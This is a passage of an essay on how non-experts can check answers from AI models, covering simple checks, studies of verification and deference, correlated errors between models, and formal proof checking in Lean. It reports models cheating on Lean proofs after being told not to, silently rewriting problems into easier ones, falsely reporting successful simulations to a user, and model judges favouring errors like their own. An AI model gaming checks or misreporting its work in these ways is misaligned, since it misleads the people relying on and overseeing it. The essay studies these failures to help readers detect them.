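A computer can try far more cases than a person can by hand. If the teacher simulates rolling 10,000 pairs of dice in a spreadsheet, the variance of the differences will usually fall within about 0.14 of 5.83. With 100 pairs, it could easily be off by 1. She can check code similarly by running it on an input whose answer she already knows, or by trying the situation she is worried about, such as two simultaneous ticket purchases.

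A reader can ask the model to write a simulation, but she should run it herself. ChatGPT's reports of successful simulations helped persuade Allan Brooks, a recruiter, that a worthless theory was sound.

Simulations reproduce the assumptions built into them. If the teacher asks for a simulation of the corrected rule, the model will probably generate independent scores, because the rule applies to independent quantities. The results will confirm that the variances add, even if her own scores are not independent. Running code has a similar limit, since it only shows what happens in the cases tried, which may not include a rare failure.

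### Opening the cited source

When a model cites a source, the reader can check that the source exists, supports the claim and covers the same situation as hers. These checks catch invented references, misattributed claims and some results carried over from a similar case, but not errors in the source itself.

Looking up the variance of a difference would show the teacher that the model's rule is wrong, and also that the full formula has a third term. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, use it to compare two estimates drawn from the same conversations:

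Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*).

The last term contains the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If the quantities are independent, the covariance is zero and only the sum remains. She cannot tell from the formula whether it is zero for her pupils.

### Asking what would be different if the claim were false

A reader can often test a claim by working out what she would see if it were false, then looking for it. If MySQL did not prevent lost updates, two simultaneous purchases would sometimes lower the seat count by one instead of two. If she can't think of anything she would see, either the claim makes no difference to her decision or she has no way of checking it herself.

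Suppose the teacher has replaced the minus sign with a plus. The corrected rule has the right units, gives a sensible answer for equal variances and matches the dice. She can now ask the same question about the word "independent". If the scores were not independent, pupils who did well before the course would also tend to do well after it. They do, because they are the same pupils. Here are five of them:

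| Pupil | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| C | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| D | 11 | 14 | +3 |
| E | 13 | 12 | −1 |

The scores have a variance of 4 both before and after the course, so the corrected rule gives 8 for the variance of the changes. But the changes average 1 point, and their squared distances from that average are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, so the variance is actually 1.6. The full formula also gives 1.6. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8, so the covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2, and 4 + 4 − 2 × 3.2 = 1.6.

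This mistake could change her conclusion. If 20 pupils showed the same pattern, with an average gain of 1 point, the standard error of that gain would be about 0.28 points, and the gain would be 3.5 times its standard error. If she used 8 as the variance, she would get a standard error of 0.63 and a ratio of only 1.6. Statisticians usually look for a ratio of about two, so she would dismiss an improvement for which she had good evidence.

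The rule is correct for independent quantities, and the model stated that condition, but two tests taken months apart may sound independent to a newcomer. Testing the rule on dice could not have revealed the problem, because dice rolls are independent. She might have found it by imagining a class in which each pupil's second score matches the first. The changes would then have no variance, but the rule would still give 8. She would probably think of that case only after asking how her scores arose.

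### A precise question to a specialist

If the teacher asks a statistician whether variances add when the quantities are independent, the statistician will say yes, and the teacher will still be using the wrong number. A better question is "I tested the same 20 pupils twice. Can I add the variances of the two sets of scores?" The statistician can then tell her in one sentence to work out each pupil's change in score and take the variance of those changes.

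This question works because it includes the fact the answer depends on. A newcomer may not know which fact that is, so describing where the data came from is safer than asking only about the formula. The engineer could likewise have named her database, its setting and the two customers who both read 10. A reader could also put the same questions to a second model, although it may make the same mistakes as the first.

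The table compares the checks. In its last column, "sign" means the model's minus sign, and "pairing" means using the corrected rule on two scores from the same pupil.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs | Error found in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Missing or mismatched quantities | Wrong numbers and signs | Units of each quantity | Neither |
| Order of magnitude | Results wrong by a factor of ten or more | Smaller errors | A trusted value for comparison | Neither |
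| Extreme or special case | Formulas that give absurd results | Errors that vanish in the chosen case | Some idea of what should happen | Sign |
| Small example by hand | Faulty rules and derivations | Conditions that the example meets | Definitions and arithmetic | Sign |
| Simulation or running the code | Failures in the cases tried | Rare cases and built-in assumptions | Basic computing and a known answer | Sign |
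| Cited source | Invented or misattributed claims | Errors in the source | Ability to find the passage | Sign, and a hint of the pairing |
| "What if it were false?" | Claims and conditions with visible consequences | Claims with no consequence she can observe | Knowledge of her own situation | Both |
| Question to a specialist | Most errors, including missing conditions | Anything that depends on facts she leaves out | A specialist and the relevant facts | Both |

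### How often people check

Most people say they check at least some of what models tell them. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), no more than 8% of the students who used a model for an assignment said they had not verified its output. The method they used most consistently was reasoning through the answer themselves, which 71% to 82% reported doing, depending on the assignment. That works best in a subject the student already partly knows. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear, which will miss most subtle errors.

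Biswas and Lin used a model to classify 489,283 replies that users wrote to chatbots in real conversations. About three quarters responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, and only 28.7% of those questioned or disputed it. The records can't show whether users also checked other sources. Many of the questions were probably poor checks, because asking a model "Are you sure?" brings in no outside evidence.

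Users also had few sources to open. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A small audit suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms, which would reduce 31.9% to about 21%. The released records may also be missing some links that users saw.

Even experts tend not to check citations. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts who carefully compared a system's answers with the papers they had asked about. When the system included full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them, and others came across wrong ones by accident. According to Hofmann and colleagues, physics students seldom test their own results with special cases unless asked to, but several studies found that they do so more after explicit teaching.

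### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested software designed to make people pause and think about an AI's advice. The study predates today's chatbots and used a simulated AI that suggested how to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. The AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

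When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the slower designs. The slower designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm.

Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the slower designs and 56% without them. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on questions it got wrong. Participants also found the slower designs more complex. In the dermatology experiments, deciding before seeing the AI's answer also made almost no difference to final accuracy.

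*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three newer designs on 400 people, using GPT-4o advice that was wrong about half the time. One design added a disclaimer telling readers to verify the information and "adapt it to your specific problem". Another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The third gave the argument but left readers to work out which answer it supported. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The table shows how often they switched to the model's answer on law-school admission questions when it differed from their own.

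| Design | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but apparently right advice too. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio between the two (p = 0.04). None of the designs did so in a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. The paper reports 12 comparisons of this ratio, so one result this strong could easily be chance. A warning that appears under every answer may also lose its effect as people get used to it.

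Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so the designs could encourage thought but not provide anything new to check. That may be why caution mostly did not lead to better judgement. On the law questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. Raees and Papangelis's review lists designs that force people to think among the more successful ones, although the results for reliance on AI were mixed overall.

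### Comparing an answer with its source

People judge AI answers better when they can see the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read a model's explanation. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, but its explanation sometimes contradicted a wrong one.

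| What the reader saw | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | about 84% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | about 98% | about 60% |

The acceptance rates are not in the paper but can be calculated from its averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 81% to 86% and did not differ significantly between the groups, because readers of explanations missed more errors but accepted nearly all the right answers. They were also about as confident as everyone else, so they had no sense that they were missing more errors.

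When an answer summarised several parts of an article, readers judged it more accurately with the whole text than with the explanation. Three paragraphs may leave out something the reader needs, and people who had only those tended to reject too many answers. All of these readers had a much easier task than the teacher or the engineer, because the right answer was always somewhere in the article.

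### When a check costs more than it saves

The figures from Irons and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to catch an error. For 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, reading three paragraphs took about 13 minutes longer than reading the model's explanations. People caught about 12 more errors that way, or roughly one per extra minute, but also wrongly rejected about 10 more right answers. If only 3 of the 100 answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, each extra error caught would have taken more than 10 minutes, and people would have wrongly rejected about 14 more right answers than with the explanations.

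In general, a check is worth doing if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the explanation is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check exposes the error, *L* is the loss from acting on it, and *t* is the cost of the check, including any false alarms. Suppose an explanation has a 5% chance of being wrong and a ten-minute check would expose half of such errors. The check pays for itself if acting on an error would cost more than 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. That is easily true of software that sells theatre seats, but not of a fact the reader looked up out of curiosity.

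The value of *c* matters as much as the time a check takes. Checking the units of the teacher's formula takes seconds but has no chance of exposing the wrong sign. Rolling 10,000 dice wouldn't show that her scores are paired either. Subtracting each pupil's first score from the second takes a few minutes and gives the correct variance regardless of the model's answer.

Deeper checks usually take more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by assuming that people find the obvious errors first and then need more demanding methods, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. If all the checks together take longer than doing the work without a model, there is no point in using one. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using models to find research papers because the models invented so many that finding the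 real ones took at least as long as an ordinary search.

Readers can save time by checking only some answers, but they need a way to choose which ones. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, estimates that reviewers have to check everything from a tool that doesn't indicate its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could skip about half of its output and usually stay within the permitted error rate. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the reviewing only slightly further, to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the permitted error rate.

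When several people use the same explanation, recording a check can save the others from repeating it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten colleagues each do the same ten-minute check, they spend 100 minutes in total. If the first one writes down what she tested, on which case and with what result, the others can test a condition she did not.

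## When is it reasonable to trust without checking the content?

Nobody has time to check every explanation, and a newcomer has no way to check some claims. She then has to go by what she knows about the source. Philosophers have long discussed this problem with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a fake one. In 1985, John Hardwig argued that laypeople can gain knowledge by relying on experts, but that this reliance is blind, because they usually lack the experts' reasons and could not judge those reasons properly anyway.

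Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but thinks she can still have reasons to believe that the expert's are good. When a stranger states a theorem, it matters whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old, even to someone who cannot follow the proof. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he looks to the experts rather than the disputed question because their training gives them a large advantage over the novice on that question. The paper itself favors abandoning the problem, as its title suggests.

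### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice cannot judge most statements in an expert's argument. Goldman suggests that she can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He is warier of relying on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Such replies are almost useless as a sign of expertise in language models, which are always fluent.

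Unanswered objections might still help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that could read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used only models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with a debate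 than when answering alone.

The debaters in the first experiment could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Someone learning a technical field rarely has a text that settles the dispute. Readers in Palod and colleagues' experiment had no such text, and they judged only about 60% of answers correctly, even when they were given arguments for and against.

Benchmark scores serve as credentials for models. A score shows that a model can answer questions whose answers specialists already know, and leading models now do this better than many specialists. But a score is an average over many topics, so the engineer with the booking program could not tell from a high score on database questions whether the model confuses MySQL with PostgreSQL.

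Evidence of an expert's interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI developers want satisfied customers, and training a model on human approval can reward answers that merely look right. This is some reason to be cautious about all models, but it gives little help in choosing between two of them, because most developers train their models in similar ways. Goldman sees the same difficulty when a whole discipline shares a bias.

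### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. This seems circular, because judging an expert's past answers would itself take expertise, but he points out that many claims become checkable later. Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, other people can infer that she has knowledge they lack. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can see that the car now starts, and with so many possible faults, a mechanic is unlikely to keep fixing cars by guessing.

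A model's user can collect this kind of evidence whenever a program runs or a repair works, but she needs quite a lot of it. If she picks 60 answers at random, checks them properly and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. She would need about 300 such answers to lower that limit to 1%. She may also count mistakes as successes until they surface. The booking program, for example, would have seemed to work every day until two customers bought at the same time.

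The more serious objection is that a good record on familiar questions may not extend to unfamiliar ones. People can most easily check answers in their own field, and models have the most training data on common questions. Riehl, for example, noticed subtle errors mainly at the frontier of mathematics. Suppose a model errs on 1% of common questions and 20% of unusual ones. More often than not, it would answer 60 common questions without a mistake, and the reader would have learned nothing about its accuracy on unusual ones. Human experts also make mistakes outside their specialty, but they often know where it ends and refer people to someone else.

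A reader can partly meet this objection by building the model's track record in the field she is asking about. The engineer could have asked the model questions that the MySQL manual answers. Ten correct replies would rule out only error rates above about 26%, but if the model had confused MySQL with PostgreSQL even once, that would have been a useful warning.

Records also go out of date when developers replace their models. Goldman argues that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable expertise. New versions of a model usually improve on the old ones, but not in every respect, as GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions show.

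### What agreement between two models is worth

A reader with no track record to go on might ask a second model. Its agreement tells her less if the two models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, which statisticians call *correlated errors*. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If they miss the same 10, they agree on every question, and 10 of the 100 shared answers are wrong. If their errors are independent, they would agree on about 82 questions and be wrong on only about 1 of those.

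| How the errors are related | Both right | Both wrong | Models disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 1 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Second model errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong | 86 | 6 | 8 | 6.5% |
| Second model always repeats the first | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10.0% |

The models in the middle row agree more often than models with independent errors would, and their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Disagreement would alert the reader to 4 of the first model's 10 errors, compared with 9 if the errors were independent.

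Goldman reaches the bottom row by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. He shows this by comparing how likely the evidence is if a claim *H* is true with how likely it is if *H* is false. If *X* and *Y* stand for two advisers each asserting *H*, the ratio is

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

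The last factor is the second adviser's contribution. If *Y* is as likely to agree with *X* when *H* is false as when it is true, that factor is 1 and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence, even if *Y* sometimes disagrees. For the models in the table, assuming they err equally often on true and false claims, one model's "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 9. Agreement between two independent models multiplies the odds by 81, but with the overlap in the middle row, it multiplies them by only about 14.

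Goldman thinks scientists are usually independent enough for their agreement to be some evidence that they are right, because they look for faults in one another's reasoning. He gives more weight to a small group of independent experts than to a larger group that follows the same leaders.

### How much models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different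 companies.

That 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, whereas the table assumes a rate at which the second model is also wrong, whether or not the answers match. With four options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the reader can see that something is wrong. If the models in the table's middle row faced four options and 60% of their shared errors matched, about 4.0% of their agreed answers would be wrong, instead of 6.5%.

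In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They also had models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, which had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%. Markers generally gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy did not fully explain this.

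These models are now old, but newer ones overlap too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. (The middle row of the table also works out at 0.56.) The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

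*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. For these three it gives 1.41. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. In a separate comparison that added three Gemini models, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were much less accurate, at about 66%, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Even so, on these figures, about 5% of agreed answers would be wrong whether a strong model was paired with a weak one or with another strong one. The weak model would also disagree with the strong one on about 35% of questions, compared with about 6% for a second strong model, so the reader would have far more disagreements to settle, most of them false alarms.

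Asking more models does not remove the risk of error. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). No vote among them could have got those right, although a few of the 17 may be faults in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a reader could not have known which one.

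Agreement between models can still be useful when they make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that choosing the answer that models agree on can work better than using models trained to score each step of a solution, and that the benefit is greater when the models' errors overlap less. Disagreement is useful however much the errors overlap, because it shows that at least one model is wrong. In the physics projects described earlier, Hsu and Schwartz had several models check one another, and some errors got past all of them.

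### Asking the same model again

Asking the same model a question several times is easier than consulting another model, and it reveals some errors. If the answers vary, the model is uncertain. But this check misses errors that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer repeated it. As models grew larger, errors that varied became much rarer, but self-consistent errors did not.

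Checking whether a model's answers vary can't catch errors that were selected because the model repeats them. More importantly, these errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, so repeated agreement becomes less reassuring. Checking with a different model helped more. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure probably understates the overlap between current models, because both models are old and it counts only cases where the second model repeated the same error consistently.

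When a model reasons before answering, getting the same answer repeatedly may be even less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions where a vote among the answers could change the result.

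The difference between scatter and shared error is clearest in numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Each model's repeated estimates varied independently around its own average, so averaging them removes that variation. But the models' averages tended to be off in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Averaging across many models would leave most of that error in place. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

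### Combining a person's judgement with the model's

A person may give a better second opinion than another model if people and models err on different questions and the person hasn't already seen the model's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a simple way to use this difference. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

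The researchers recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets on yes-or-no tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrests. Their procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice and then decided (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and it did better in all ten datasets. It requires a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

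The procedure beat ordinary advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right, but did 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The procedure also needs people who can do the task. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the procedure would be right only about 70% of the time, well below the AI alone. When Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with advice that came with explanations, it did worse in three of 16 comparisons, all on these reviews. A newcomer to a field may be in a similar position to these readers. The engineer could not have judged Repeatable Read independently, but a colleague who ran MySQL databases could have, if the engineer had asked before mentioning the model's answer.

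### The case for deference

People who cannot tell good advice from bad might do best to follow the model every time. On a yes-or-no question, overriding it helps only if their objections are right more often than not. Berger and colleagues' averages give a rough test of this, since the person and the AI at first disagreed on about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13.

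| What happens when they disagree | Right decisions out of 34 |
|---|---|
| The person keeps her own answer | 13 |
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | about 17.5 |
| A second person decides independently | about 21 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 21 |

People who weighed the AI's advice for themselves did better than if they had ignored it, but worse than if they had always followed it. On these averages, always following the AI did as well as consulting a second person, and cost nothing. Whether always following the AI helps depends on who is more accurate. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so always following it would have made them less accurate.

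When a question has more than two possible answers, the reader and the model can both be wrong, so the reader should ask whether her alternative is right more often than the model's answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people's alternatives were right less often than the model's answers.

Even a perceptive reader can make more mistakes by overriding a good model than by trusting it. Suppose the model gets 5 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A reader rejects 4 of those 5 answers, but she also rejects 10% of the 95 right ones, or 9.5 on average. Only 4 of her 13.5 objections are justified, about 30%. If she reversed the model's answer every time she objected, she would end up with 10.5 mistakes instead of 5. She can find out whether this describes her by recording each objection and what a later check showed.

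Her doubts are still worth investigating. An answer she objects to has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for answers overall. The 13.5 answers she objects to contain four fifths of the errors, and she can test those answers directly or take them to a specialist.

### Errors that are costly or shared

The case for deference so far treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose that wrongly accepting an answer costs *L*, and that wrongly rejecting one costs *F*, perhaps the time it takes to do the job another way. If an objection has a chance *q* of being right, acting on it pays when

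*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *F*.

With *q* at 30%, that holds if a missed error is at least about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. For a biologist choosing between two ways to draw a graph, the ratio is well below 2.4. For the engineer it is well above, since a false alarm means an afternoon spent on a safer design, and a missed error could leave ticket holders without seats. So she should act on doubts that are probably mistaken, although she will be wrong more often on average.

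Deference also creates a problem that no single reader sees, because people who rely on the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each rely on a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong on 5% of questions, independently of the others. On any question, about 50 people get the wrong answer, and the other 950 can correct them. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model that is wrong equally often and gives everyone the same answer, they are all wrong together on 5% of questions. The average number of errors is the same, but when the model is wrong, nobody in the group has a different answer that could reveal the mistake.

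Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for a similar job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error. But if one model underrates an applicant, the others will probably do so too. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model, and best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones, though also more alike.

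When many people defer to AI, the other kinds of evidence become weaker too. If the engineer asks a colleague about Repeatable Read and he learned about it from the same model, his agreement adds no evidence. She can find out by asking how he knows. An answer such as "we lost bookings that way last year" comes from outside the model, and it would count even if every model she consulted disagreed. Track records depend on people with this kind of experience, because someone has to notice when an answer turns out to be wrong.

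## What do proof checkers and tests settle?

In mathematics, unlike most subjects, a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. Mathematicians call this *formal verification*, and a program that does it is a *proof assistant*.

Tom Hales turned to a proof checker because journal referees, after years of review, could not certify all of his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, and his proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. The formal version took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, according to The Indian Express. AI models have since made such work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean, a proof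 assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research.

### How Lean checks a proof

Work in Lean starts from definitions. For example, a natural number *n* is even if there is a natural number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. Next comes a formal statement, such as

for all *m* and *n*, if *m* is even and *n* is even, then *m* + *n* is even.

The proof is a small program, called a proof term. Its inputs are *m*, *n* and evidence that both are even, which by the definition is a number *a* with *m* = *a* + *a* and a number *b* with *n* = *b* + *b*. To show that *m* + *n* is even, it returns *a* + *b* and a chain of basic arithmetic rules that turns *m* + *n* into (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). If it returned *a* × *b* instead, no such chain would exist and the proof would fail.

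A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the proof term produces the evidence the statement requires. People and models can find the proof term by any method, even guessing, because the kernel checks only the result. The kernel rejects a wrong proof however well it is written, so Tao's worry about proofs that look flawless doesn't apply. A reader who trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without reading the proof.

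Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi warned in The Indian Express that someone could exploit any bug in the kernel. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

### What remains to be checked

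Many people who now rely on Lean are new to it. Rute noticed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) that hobbyists were using it to show that their proofs were right, and that mathematicians valued it especially when working outside their own expertise. Both groups could have a model write the Lean code, and this often worked even for people who hardly knew the language.

Tao warned in February 2026 that a Lean certificate obtained this way, without a Lean expert supervising, can be unsatisfactory or even worthless. The proof may use extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean users normally rely on three standard axioms, and anyone who adds the theorem itself as a fourth can "prove" it in one line. Lean also lets users write code that changes how it processes other code, which a dishonest author could misuse. The formal statement may also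 differ slightly from the intended one, so that the proof succeeds on a technicality. Tao thought this was most likely when a model had written both the statement and the proof.

| Possible fault | How to find it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A step that does not follow | Run Lean's kernel | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| A bug in the kernel | Run a separately written kernel | Anyone with a suitable computer |
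| An added axiom | List the axioms the theorem depends on | Anyone who knows the standard three |
| A statement that means something else | Read the statement and the definitions it uses | Someone who knows Lean and the subject |
| A written proof that differs from the code | Compare the two step by step | Someone who knows both and has plenty of time |

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a technicality that amounts to asking for the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every *n* is *n* + 0. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A model could therefore define "the smallest number that is not a sum of two natural numbers", prove that it is even, and pass every check, since 0 is even. A reader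 who did not know the convention would think that Lean had confirmed a fact about a number with that property.

Errors in statements can affect a whole project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the translations. One of them, Jack McCarthy, checked a book in which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other models.

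A model may also change the question it was asked. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes models that rewrite a problem into an easier one and never show that the two are equivalent. Jones prefers models that display their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question. Telling a model not to cheat isn't enough to prevent this. According to The Next Web, DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures already stated in Lean and found that 14% cheated after being told not to.

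### A correct theorem and a paper that did not match

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, released as a 166-page paper and a version in Lean. The Lean version took a further 17 hours to produce and check using GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

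Mathematicians soon accepted the result, mostly because of the code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the Lean version had compiled and the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. He also said that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood. The paper did not make clear which parts were important and which were routine.

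On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the code and the paper contain different arguments. One mismatch is in a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation, *N*⁻¹*F*, in terms of the function *F* it starts from. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest size that *F* and its derivatives up to order *r* can reach. The two versions are

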